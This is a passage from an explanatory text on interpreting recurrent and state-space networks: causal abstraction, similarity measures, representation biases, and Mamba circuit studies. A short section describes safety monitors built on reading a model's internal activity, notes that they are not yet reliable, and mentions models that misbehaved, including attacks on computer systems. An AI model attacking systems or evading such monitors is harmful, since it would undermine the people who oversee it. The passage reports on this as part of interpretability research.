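Linear maps are still a narrow class. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that gives the same answers as a network is a causal abstraction of it, at least for swaps between states that real inputs produce.

The two most important assumptions are that each hidden state identifies the input exactly and that every possible output has a hidden state that produces it. If the first holds, an unrestricted map can recover the whole input from the state, run the algorithm itself and store the algorithm's variables in its own coordinates. If the second holds, the map can convert those coordinates, after a swap, into a hidden state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Because the map runs the algorithm,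 the perfect score gives no information about how the network reaches its answers. An unlimited probe has the same problem, and intervening on the network doesn't remove it.

Maps of this kind have been found in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested transformers on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then chooses one. Nonlinear maps of up to eight layers reached almost perfect interchange accuracy, even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training rose roughly in step with the model's own.

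This difference is the main defence of the method. The theorem does not count against restricted maps, and if a restricted map succeeds on a trained network but fails on an untrained one, its success depends on something that training produced. Restricted maps can also fail on a trained network, as the orthogonal ones did for the up-up program. Limiting the number of swapped coordinates is another useful restriction. The accuracies in the table above come from swaps of 16 or 64 of the 128 coordinates. When Grant and colleagues allowed linear maps to swap only one coordinate in the GRUs with different symbols, accuracy stayed at 94.4% for the up-down count but fell to 75.8% for the count of Ds and 83.4% for the count of Rs.

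A restriction needs a justification, however. Linear maps are justified in recurrent networks because the next operation multiplies the state by weight matrices. Perpendicular axes are harder to justify, because nothing in a GRU's equations requires it to store two variables at right angles. The orthogonal map's failure on the GRUs that used one symbol is therefore weak evidence that they have no count. Its success on the others is stronger evidence for the program that fit, because the same restriction prevented the other program from fitting.

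Held-out tests are the second defence. The map in the theorem has to be tailored to every input, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof does not guarantee that such a map could be learned from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In one of their experiments, even the nonlinear map stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that copies part of the input, apparently because the map was too small to learn it.

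But the near-perfect scores on random transformers also came from held-out swaps, so success on new examples of a familiar kind is not enough to show that an alignment captures the network's own computation. A harder test for the counting networks would be to learn the alignment from quantities up to 10 and then test it on swaps of counts between 11 and 20. The alignment should still work there if it captures the network's own count, but fail if it has learned a separate correction for each pair of small numbers.

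## Whether representations determine the mechanism

Most of the methods so far begin with recordings of a network's hidden states. Two short arguments show why such recordings, however numerous and well analysed, may not reveal how the network works, even if a probe can find every feature it uses.

### Two arguments

Suppose that two networks have update functions $F$ and $G$, start from the same hidden state, and satisfy

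$$F(h, x) = G(h, x)$$

for every pair of state and word that occurs in the data. Both networks then pass through exactly the same states, so every probe of those states gives the same result for both. But $F$ and $G$ may still differ on other states, and an intervention can put the networks into one of those.

For example, let two units both hold +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and let the readout use only the first. At each word before the verb, $F$ leaves both units unchanged and $G$ swaps their values. The swap has no effect because the two values are always equal. Now suppose we set the second unit to −1 right after "boy" in "the boy near the cars greets". Under $F$, the first unit still holds +1 at the verb, so the network chooses "greets". Under $G$, three swaps (at "near", "the" and "cars") leave −1 in the first unit, so the network chooses "greet".

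The argument proves that recorded states alone don't determine how a network responds to interventions, but not that training produces networks with the same states and different responses. A fixed architecture can rule out such pairs. In a simple recurrent network, the update is $\tanh(Uh + Wx)$, and tanh never gives the same output for two different inputs. If two such networks agree on enough state-word pairs to span the whole space of pairs, their weight matrices are equal, so they agree everywhere. The networks in the example can differ because their states, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), lie on one line. Real states are less extreme, but if they hardly vary along some direction, the data hardly constrain what the update does along it.

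The second argument changes the coordinates of the state. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, set $h'_t = Qh_t$, and adjust the update and the readout to match:

$$F'(h', x) = Q\,F(Q^{-1}h', x), \qquad V' = VQ^{-1}$$

The new network makes the same predictions, since $V'h' = Vh$. Every linear probe $w$ also has a counterpart, $w' = (Q^{-1})^\top w$, which gives the same answers because $w' \cdot h' = w \cdot h$. But the feature may now be in different units. An earlier example had one unit that held $p + n$ and another that held $p - n$, where $n$ was the subject's number and $p$ the word's position. A change of coordinates turns this into a network with $n$ in one unit and $p$ in the other. Zeroing the $n$ unit removes only number, while zeroing either mixed unit in the original network damages both quantities.

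We therefore can't tell from behaviour and linear decodability which units carry a feature, or whether any single unit does. The architecture matters here too, because it has to be able to compute the new update. An update that is linear in the state allows any $Q$. An LSTM multiplies each cell by its own gate, so we generally can't mix its cells and still have an LSTM. We can only reorder them or flip their signs, with matching changes to the weights. For example, the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied stores "singular" as a negative value in unit 988, but an equivalent LSTM would store it as a positive one.

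The units of an LSTM are therefore not an arbitrary choice of axes, so there is reason to look for features in them. Many current transformers also contain neurons that multiply one value by another, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that these neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". But training doesn't necessarily give each feature its own unit. In the LSTM that learned to count, copying the two units that tracked the count usually failed to transfer the count.

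### 2,880 networks for each task

The two arguments concern what is possible. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) examines what training tends to produce. The study covered all 96 combinations of four architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of regularisation. Training each combination from 30 random starting points produced 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. In the first task, taken from Sussillo and Barak, a network had to remember the latest sign of each of three inputs. In the second, it had to produce a sine wave of a given frequency, and in the third, it had to add up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other.

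They compared the geometry of two networks' states using a measure called SVCCA. It keeps the directions in which each network's states vary most, then finds linear maps that make the two sets of states correlate as strongly as possible. Rotating a network's axes doesn't change the result, so the measure ignores some of the changes that the second argument allows. The networks still fell into groups by architecture and by activation function.

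Their fixed points were much more alike. The researchers found them with the search described earlier, then started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where it went, which gave a graph of the fixed points and the routes between them. On the memory task, the graphs were very similar across architectures, with the eight stable points and the saddles that Sussillo and Barak had found. On the sine-wave task, each frequency had a single fixed point, and the linear approximation around it predicted an oscillation at about the right frequency.

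Some of this agreement follows from the task. A network that may have to hold any of eight answers for a long time without input needs at least eight regions that its state doesn't leave. The researchers also discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, because the method can compare only graphs with the same number. These were less than 10% of the total, but excluding them makes the networks look more uniform.

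On the adding task, all the architectures developed approximate line attractors, but the fixed points were arranged differently depending on the activation function. The simple recurrent networks kept the sum in a single slow-fading pattern, while the gated ones spread it over many. Architecture made a bigger difference in the sentiment networks discussed earlier, where the simple network barely reacted to "not". Networks can evidently have similar fixed points and still process context differently.

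The similarity scores could also be high for untrained networks. In one comparison on the adding task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a trained and an untrained network with tanh units, and a trained and an untrained network with ReLU units. Both untrained networks resembled the trained tanh network more closely than the trained ReLU network did.

Geometric measures do have a precise meaning, however. Suppose we choose a target at random, train the best linear readout of it from each of two networks, and compare their outputs. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove that several common measures give the average agreement over many such targets. So if two networks have similar geometry, a linear readout can get much the same information from either. But the average gives no special weight to the targets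 the networks actually use, and it leaves out how one state leads to the next.

### A necessary feature with little variance

A network can use two features equally but represent one much more strongly than the other. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a feedforward network to classify lists of binary values in two ways at once. One classification depended on an easy, linear feature of the list and the other on a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network got both right on all the test data.

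In the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Yet both play the same part in the next step, where a linear classifier extracts each one. A tenfold difference in variance is only about a threefold difference in signal size, which the classifier can offset by giving the weaker signal about three times the weight.

Many common analyses treat variance as a sign of importance. In a plot of this layer's first principal components, the states cluster clearly by the easy feature and show no visible effect of the hard one. Principal component analysis missed the modifier plane in the sentiment GRU in the same way. Looking at single units doesn't solve the problem, because most units that carry the hard feature respond more strongly to the easy one.

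The bias also distorts comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on several hard features looked less like one another than like networks trained on easy features, though they all computed the same functions.

Lampinen and colleagues give two main causes for the gap. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early account for more of the variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The second cause is that a nonlinear feature can have several intermediate forms that no linear map converts into one another. For example, to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can group the four input combinations in different ways before it combines the results. The feature's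 variance may then be spread over many directions, which differ from network to network.

Similar biases appeared in transformers and convolutional networks, and a feature's position in a sequence also affected how strongly a network represented it. The two-feature network is not recurrent, so its percentages don't measure the size of the effect in an LSTM.

### Computing with encrypted states

A network could in principle compute with a feature that is almost impossible to read from its states. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting them. Each step produces new encrypted values, and decrypting those gives the result that the same step would have produced on the original data.

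A toy version of one scheme, which van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010, can do the running parity task. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit $m$, choose a random whole number $q$ and a small random whole number $r$, and compute

$$c = 101q + 2r + m$$

To decrypt $c$, divide it by 101 and check whether the remainder is even (0) or odd (1). Adding two encrypted bits gives a number that decrypts to the parity of their sum, as long as the small parts together stay below 101. A recurrent system can therefore track parity by adding each encrypted symbol to its state. Here it processes the string 1011:

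| Symbol | Encrypted symbol | State | Remainder after division by 101 | Parity so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 714 | 714 | 7 | Odd |
| 0 | 507 | 1221 | 9 | Odd |
| 1 | 409 | 1630 | 14 | Even |
| 1 | 211 | 1841 | 23 | Odd |

The state goes through the right sequence of parities, but its size gives no hint of them. Whether the state itself is even or odd doesn't help either, because this also depends on the random $q$. After the first symbol, for instance, the state is 714, an even number, and the parity is odd. (Real schemes use enormous numbers, since anyone could guess a key as small as 101.)

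The example proves that a system can compute systematically with a feature that no simple probe can find, so a failed probe doesn't show that the network doesn't use the feature. The example is a worst case, and Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why trained networks tend towards simpler formats. In an LSTM language model, the linear readout rules out such an encoding of grammatical number just before the verb, but the equations allow it at earlier words.

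### Comparing the updates

If similar mechanisms can produce states with different geometry, it makes sense to compare the updates directly. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed a way to do this from recordings, called dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). It relies on an idea that Bernard Koopman published in 1931. A nonlinear update can become linear if we follow suitable functions of the state instead of the state itself. If $x_{t+1} = x_t^2$, for example, then $\log x$ simply doubles at every step. In general this may take infinitely many functions, so DSA uses an approximation:

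1. Join each recorded state to the states from several earlier steps, to make one long vector.
2. Reduce these vectors to a smaller number of coordinates, $z_t$.
3. Fit a matrix $A$ to the transitions, so that $z_{t+1} \approx A z_t$.
4. Compare the matrices of two systems after rotating or reflecting the axes of one to match the other as closely as possible:

$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C \text{ orthogonal}} \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert$$

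Ostrow and colleagues tried this on 240 networks trained on the three-input memory task. Procrustes analysis, a geometric measure that rotates one set of states onto another, separated the networks by architecture. But the DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier that predicted architecture from them did little better than chance. This agrees with the similar fixed points that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found.

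Ostrow and colleagues also tested the converse case, in which the geometry is similar but the dynamics differ. They used three kinds of noisy network that model how an animal adds up evidence before a decision. The first has two stable points and amplifies small differences, the second has a line attractor and preserves them, and the third has a single stable point and lets them fade. They adjusted the inputs to the second and third kinds so that these networks' average paths were indistinguishable from those of the first.

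A made-up network with one unit and the update $h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t$ shows how this can work. With the right inputs, the state goes from 0 through 1, 2 and 3 whatever the value of $a$:

| Effect of the update | $a$ | Inputs | What remains of a nudge of 1 after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fades | 0.9 | 1, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Preserves | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Amplifies | 1.1 | 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.21 |

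The three updates produce identical paths and differ only in how they respond to a nudge. In the experiment, the nudges came from the networks' own noise. Procrustes analysis of the average paths could not easily distinguish the three kinds of network, but DSA, fitted to the separate noisy runs, made it possible to classify them almost perfectly. However, the test favoured DSA, because averaging had removed the noise from the data used in the Procrustes analysis.

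Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, tested DSA on networks that learned a task made up of several simpler ones. They trained some networks on one or more of the simpler tasks, froze everything but the input weights, and then trained these networks on the full task. The more of the simpler tasks a network had already learned, the more its dynamics should have resembled those of a network that learned the full task without frozen weights. Of the three measures tested, only DSA ranked the networks in the expected order.

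### Inputs, and the wrong kind of match

DSA treats a system as if it had no input, so it may classify two similar systems as different if their inputs differ. This is a serious problem for a language model, whose state changes with every word. In *InputDSA*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) therefore fit a second matrix, $B$, for the input $u_t$, so that $z_{t+1} \approx A z_t + B u_t$. They tested this on four kinds of simulated network, made by pairing each of two recurrent matrices with each of two input matrices. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, comparing recurrent dynamics scored 0.94, against 0.6 for DSA, and comparing input effects scored 0.83.

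This model adds the effect of the input to the effect of the state. But much of what the LSTM and the GRU do with sentences depends on multiplying the two, as when unit 1150 closes the gates to "cars" or when "not" reverses the effect of "bad". One $A$ and one $B$ for the whole sentence would have difficulty capturing these interactions.

A more basic criticism concerns the rotation in step 4. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, start from what it means for two systems to have the same dynamics. Two updates $f$ and $g$ are conjugate if there is a one-to-one map $\phi$ between their states such that

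$$\phi(f(s)) = g(\phi(s))$$

for every state $s$. Updating the first system and then translating its state gives the same result as translating first and then updating the second system. The change of coordinates in the second argument is an example, with $\phi(h) = Qh$ and the same words as input to both networks.

Each such map between states also determines how the functions of the state have to change, and so which matrices DSA should use to align the two systems. DSA allows any rotation instead. Godara and colleagues show that this can go wrong in both directions:

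- **Different systems can match.** Let one system's states be endless sequences of two symbols and another's be endless sequences of three, and let both updates shift the sequence by one place. The exact linear versions of these systems match after an infinite-dimensional rotation. But $2^n$ states of the first system return to where they started after $n$ steps, compared with $3^n$ of the second, and no one-to-one map can turn one into the other.
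- **Equivalent systems can fail to match.** If $\phi$ stretches some regions of the state space and compresses others, the right alignment is generally not a rotation, so DSA never tries it.

Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), begins with a family of candidate maps $\phi_\theta$. For each candidate, it works out the matrix $P_\theta$ that this map implies, and then measures how well that matrix aligns the two fitted operators:

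$$d = \min_\theta \frac{\lVert P_\theta A_1 - A_2 P_\theta \rVert}{\lVert P_\theta \rVert}$$

One test used two different sets of functions to describe the same ten systems, which should have left the distances between the systems unchanged. The distances correlated with the original ones at 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA. Another test used time delays, as DSA normally does, and compared a simple system with distorted copies of itself. The CSA distance never rose above about 0.08, while the DSA distance, scaled for comparison, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the distortion grew.

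These systems had a single variable, and the family of candidates always included the true map. For an LSTM with hundreds of units, nobody knows which family to choose. Allowing every possible map wouldn't work, for much the same reason that unrestricted maps are useless in causal abstraction. If neither of two recorded paths revisits a state, an unrestricted map can pair their states in order, so any two systems will seem to match.

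The criticism doesn't overturn the main results of Ostrow and colleagues, since they knew how their three noisy networks worked and the fixed points of the memory networks provide separate evidence. But it means that a DSA distance between two unfamiliar networks, large or small, is weak evidence by itself. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster version with the same limitation, since it keeps the same kind of alignment.

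### How much of the mechanism is needed

Some researchers think we can say what a network represents without knowing the mechanism. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a pragmatic standard from neuroscience, under which a pattern of activity represents something if we can reliably decode it and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. By this standard, the English LSTM represents the subject's number, because probes can decode it and Giulianelli and colleagues changed the choice of verb by editing the network's activity at the subject. We can apply this standard without tracing every weight, and it excludes information that a network encodes but never uses.

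However, it leaves out a lot. The hand-built cells A and C both meet it on short sentences, and we can predict that C will fail on longer ones only if we know what controls their gates. Knowing the mechanism also helped with the real LSTM. Lakretz and colleagues used the way its few long-range units store number to predict which nested sentences would cause trouble, and Italian models did have trouble with them. This is the best argument for studying mechanisms, because a list of decodable features, even one confirmed by interventions, would not have shown them which sentences to test.

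Interventions also don't show that the list of features is complete. Researchers usually use tools such as regression or principal component analysis to choose which features to change, so they may never test a weakly represented one. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effects of others and make it look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and asking which features account for each part of it. In their two-feature network, this would soon show that the prominent feature explains only one of the two answers. They acknowledge that this approach is much harder for systems with richer behaviour.

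Other researchers put practical uses first. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving particular safety problems directly. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

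Knowing what a model was representing when it acted can be useful even if nobody can say how it computed the representation. It can help people catch problems they may miss by reading the model's output, since models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. It can also help them investigate cases in which models have misbehaved, including attacks on real computer systems.

The Jacobian lens is a readout of this sort. It averages Jacobians over many positions in a text to get one linear map per layer, which translates the layer's activity into concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that fits separate Jacobians to different clusters of activity and discards those that give poor readouts. In their tests, this version was better at revealing the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning. Their work concerns transformers, and they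 present it as preliminary.

Such a readout can be useful without explaining the mechanism, provided it detects the behaviour in question in realistic tests. But good results on familiar inputs don't guarantee the same on unfamiliar ones, and the representation biases suggest that simple concepts may be easier to detect than complicated ones. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating internal activity into text, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

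## State-space and looped language models

A transformer carries no hidden state from word to word, but two newer designs have brought recurrence back into language modelling. State-space models such as Mamba carry a fixed-size state along the text, as an LSTM does. Looped transformers apply the same layers several times, so their recurrence is over depth. Mamba's state update is much simpler than an LSTM's, so its mechanisms may be easier to find.

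### Mamba's update

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced a recurrent model whose three-billion-parameter version outperformed transformers of the same size. Each layer has many channels, and each channel has a small state vector of its own. For a single channel, the update and the output are

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is one number, the channel's input at word $t$, and a short convolution has already mixed some information from the preceding few words into it. $A_t$ scales each entry of the old state, $B_t$ determines how the input enters, and $C_t$ reads the state out. (The output also includes a direct copy of the input, which bypasses the state.)

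All three depend on the current input. The most important dependence runs through the step size $\Delta_t$, a positive number:

$$\Delta_t = \log(1 + e^{z_t}), \qquad A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}$$

The layer computes $z_t$ as a weighted sum of its whole input at word $t$, plus a constant. The entries of $A$ are learned negative numbers, and $B_t$ grows with $\Delta_t$. A large step size $\Delta_t$ therefore erases the old state and writes the new input, while a small one keeps the old state and adds almost none of the new input.

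Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, with one entry per state, $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, the update becomes

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\, h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

This looks like a GRU, except that a Mamba layer computes $g_t$ from its input alone, without the previous hidden state.

Suppose such a channel stores grammatical number and receives an input of +1 at "boy", −1 at "cars" and 0 at other words. If $\Delta_t$ is 4 at "boy" and 0.02 at "near", "the" and "cars", the state is 0.98 after "boy" and still 0.90 after "cars". If $\Delta_t$ were 4 at "cars" too, the state would end at −0.96.

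### What a linear update makes easier

Once we know $A_t$ and $B_t$ for every word, the state after word $T$ is a sum with one term per word:

$$h_T = \sum_{s=1}^{T} \left( \prod_{t=s+1}^{T} A_t \right) B_s x_s$$

In the example, "boy" contributes 0.92 and "cars" contributes −0.02. The formula is exact, unlike the linear approximations of the sentiment networks, which missed part of each step.

Edits are also easier to follow than in an LSTM, where they can spread to other cells through the gates. Changing a Mamba state does not change the later values of $A_t$ and $B_t$ in the same layer, so the edit only shrinks by the product of the $A_t$ and does not spread to other parts of that layer's state. It can still affect higher layers.

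The recurrent Jacobian within a layer is $A_t$, so an entry's memory time is $1/(\Delta_t |A|)$ words. Gu and Dao initialize $A$ with entries of −1, −2, −3 and so on, and start with step sizes of roughly 0.001 to 0.1. The first entry of a channel therefore starts with a memory time of 10 to 1,000 words, and each word can lengthen or shorten it.

The equations rule out some algorithms. The simplest linear way to track running parity is to store +1 or −1 and multiply it by −1 at every 1, but Mamba's $A_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying by it never flips a sign. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, recounts a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that linear recurrent networks with only positive eigenvalues cannot solve parity, and notes that Mamba-3 uses complex numbers in its update for this reason. Yet a linear probe could read parity almost perfectly from the last layer of a four-layer Mamba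 that Jiang trained on strings of 40 symbols. The network must compute parity some other way, at least for strings of that length.

### What stays difficult

The sum explains how the words combine for given step sizes, but not why the step size was small at "cars". In the English LSTM, unit 1150 signalled to the gates in its own layer that a verb was still to come. A Mamba layer's gates can't access its own state, so the signal has to come from a lower layer or from the few words within reach of the convolution. This narrows the search for the signal's source, but the lower layer's step sizes also need explaining, and there are nonlinear functions between the layers, so the model as a whole is far from linear in its words.

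The entries of the state also have no obvious meaning. Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, contrast Mamba with HiPPO, an earlier framework whose state holds the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the past input. One can therefore approximately reconstruct the past input from HiPPO's state, but newer models learn their own dynamics and lose this property. Goffinet and colleagues built variants that keep the polynomial but let a learned signal speed up the model's clock at informative inputs, much as a larger $\Delta_t$ does. In a copying task, the signal rose at the symbols the model had to copy and stayed low at the others.

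The case for linear probes is also weaker for Mamba than for an LSTM. An LSTM applies fixed weights to its hidden state, as a linear probe does, but Mamba reads its state through $C_t$, which changes from word to word.

This may partly explain a failure in *Lost in State Space* (2026), which tested a pretrained 130-million-parameter Mamba on five language tasks. Probes on the raw final state predicted only the most common class. The model's vectors for unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, so they pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Small differences between such vectors can still carry information, and the model predicts text from its state, so the result is weak evidence that the state lacks linguistic information.

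There are still few studies of language in these models compared with transformers. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) calls it an open question whether the limited capacity of a recurrent state changes the kinds of concepts a model learns. The most detailed studies of Mamba cover facts, names and text boundaries, but not subject-verb agreement.

### Facts and names in 2024

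In 2024, several groups tried existing methods for transformers on Mamba. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues adapted ROME, a method that locates a fact in a model and then edits it with a small change to one weight matrix. They traced factual associations to Mamba's middle layers. A successful edit doesn't confirm the traced location, however. According to Jiang and Zhang, a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues found that this kind of tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit.

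Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 48-layer model on prompts that introduce three people and then name two of them again. For example, a prompt can introduce Isaac, Lucas and Lauren and end with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct next word is "Lucas", the only name that has appeared once. The model predicted the correct name about 96% of the time.

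To find where names travel between word positions, they blocked this traffic in every layer by feeding in activity from a prompt with different names. They then restored one layer at a time until accuracy returned to about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were necessary every time, and layer 39 always came first. Within layer 39, they could follow several steps:

- **Shift.** The convolution moves each name's information one word forward, for reasons they could not explain.
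- **Store.** The state takes in the name at that next position.
- **Release.** The layer delivers the information that matters for the answer only at the last word of the prompt.

They tested the stored format by subtracting the average input for one name and adding the average for another. This changed the model's answer as intended more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much less well in the fourth and fifth positions, where names appear for the second time. The input at layer 39 therefore seems to encode whether a name is a repeat.

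That mark provides most of the solution to the task, and it comes from earlier layers, since the convolution in layer 39 reaches back only two words, too few to find the first mention. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found where the model stores information and changed what was stored there, but they did not establish how the earlier layers detect a repeated name or how the later ones decode the answer. They also plotted $\Delta_t$ to see when the layer added or removed information, but did not find it very insightful.

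A mechanism that matters for one task may not matter for another. Jiang reports that Arora and colleagues (2025) traced Mamba's ability to continue a repeated sequence to its short convolution rather than its state. When Jiang removed the convolution from small trained models, accuracy fell by 12.6 points on a task about the order of permutations and by 6.8 points on parity, but did not fall on counting open brackets.

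### Two sets of heads for one signal

Since $\Delta_t$ controls what Mamba keeps and writes, it seems a natural way to identify what each part of the model does. Jiang and Zhang tested this with a phenomenon they call the state sink. $\Delta_t$ is often unusually large at boundaries in a text, such as the opening marker or a line break.

In the original Mamba (Mamba-1), each channel has its own $\Delta_t$. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, and all channels in a head share one $\Delta_t$. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains that a single decay factor between 0 and 1 then scales the head's entire state.

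Jiang and Zhang's probe compares averages and requires no training. For each head, they subtracted the mean of $z_t$ at ordinary tokens from its mean at the opening marker. They counted a head as a specialist if this difference exceeded 0.5 for the opening marker but not for line breaks or the other classes they measured. In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, 254 heads qualified, about 5% of the total.

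When Jiang and Zhang suppressed the output of these heads, the loss on the first eight tokens of a text rose by 1.84 nats more than it did for random sets of the same size. (A rise of one nat means that the model gives the right token about 2.7 times less probability.) The model's success at retrieving a fact from a text of 1,024 tokens also fell from 30 out of 30 trials to none, while suppressing a random set did not impair retrieval.

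But a second probe, which simply took the 254 heads with the highest activation, shared only 13 heads with the first and had at least as large an effect. In the smaller model, the two sets share 11 heads. The table shows the rise in loss in nats, relative to random sets, with and without the shared heads.

| Model and tokens scored | Specialists | Highest activation | Specialists, shared heads left out | Highest activation, shared heads left out |
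|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

The last two columns show a less clear-cut result than the small overlap suggests. Two completely separate sets both have a clear effect only in the bottom row. At the start of a text in the larger model, the second set's effect depends almost entirely on the 13 shared heads. In the smaller model, once the shared heads are left out, disabling the specialists does less damage than disabling random heads. Jiang and Zhang's conclusion still holds, since neither probe found all the heads that matter and the shared heads don't account for everything. The overlap may also be small partly because the definition of a specialist excludes any head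 that responds to two kinds of boundary.

The excluded "dual" heads, which make up 35% of the total in the larger model, are another reason for caution. They respond very similarly to the opening marker and to line breaks, but suppressing them did not reproduce the specialists' effects. On line breaks in Wikipedia text, suppressing the dual heads did 5.79 nats less damage than suppressing random heads, while suppressing the specialists did 7.42 nats more.

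### Changing Δ and changing the output

Jiang and Zhang then kept the specialist set fixed and changed $\Delta_t$ itself. The next table gives the rise in loss, in nats, for the start of a text and for line breaks.

| Model | Δ set to zero | Δ set to a median | Output suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130 million | 3.02 / 0.93 | 0.30 / 0.65 | 3.97 / 1.15 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8 billion | 1.71 / 0.03 | 0.39 / 3.03 | 1.87 / 0.62 |
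| Mamba-2, 1.3 billion | 0.10 / −0.08 | 0.09 / −0.03 | 1.49 / 3.74 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 1.73 / 7.32 |

In Mamba-2, changing the signal that the probe reads raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads are important, but apparently not because their step size reacts to boundaries.

Suppressing a head's output is a much less specific intervention, since it removes everything the head does. The heads also remain selective when $\Delta_t$ is fixed, because $B_t$ and $C_t$ still vary with the input. Jiang and Zhang acknowledge that their test shows where an intervention has an effect, not which pathway produces it.

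In Mamba-1, the probe did track the causal effect at the start of a text. Changing $\Delta_t$ in the specialist channels or suppressing their output had a far larger effect than doing the same to random channels. But these were not the only important channels. In the retrieval test on the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, removing other channels with equally strong activity also reduced success to zero.

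The contrast between the two versions also has a technical weakness, because "set to zero" means something different in each. In Mamba-1, a channel with $\Delta_t = 0$ neither forgets nor writes anything. In Mamba-2, the intervention removes only the input-dependent part, and a learned constant still sets the step size. With the median, the gap between the versions at the start of a text is much smaller.

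Jiang and Zhang attribute this to the architecture. When each channel has its own step size, some channels can specialise in the start of a text and others in line breaks. A Mamba-2 head uses one step size for many channels, so it may have to handle several kinds of boundary at once, and each kind is then handled by a set of heads that overlaps with the others. They predict the same problem in any model that "gates more coarsely than it computes".

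One control supports this. If the pattern arose only because heads are bigger units than channels, grouping Mamba-1's channels at random should reproduce it. Instead, about 29% of the random groups were specialists at every group size, compared with 5% of Mamba-2's heads. But the two versions also differ in head size, state size and training data, so shared step sizes remain a plausible cause whose effect nobody has isolated.

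### Steering through a bottleneck

An intervention can also improve a model even if the researchers have misunderstood what was wrong with it. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, analysed a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and found an abrupt change in several statistics at layer 20. They interpreted this as a bottleneck, where much of the model's information has to pass through a few parameters. They selected 668 of the 768 "subspaces" in that layer as sensitive to $\Delta$, then multiplied the activity of most of these by 2 or 5.

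With factors tuned on general text, the same procedure raised performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. This shows that the activity affects performance and that its usual strength is not the best for these tasks. It doesn't show what information passes through the layer or which operation restricts it. The selection does little to narrow this down, because it kept 87% of the subspaces. It measured how much their activity varied across inputs, not how they responded to a change in $\Delta$.

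The control experiments raise another doubt. On a test of instruction following, steering the chosen subspaces left accuracy at 72.5%, the same as without steering, although the main results include a gain on the same benchmark. The choice of target clearly matters, since steering random subspaces lowered accuracy to 67.0% and steering other layers lowered it to between 59.0% and 69.0%.

Mohan and colleagues also trained a modified architecture, Stable-Mamba, which did better on long texts. It combines several changes, including an added form of attention and updates at several timescales. The researchers did not test these changes separately, so the improvement can't confirm that the bottleneck caused the original model's problems.

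### Recurrence over depth

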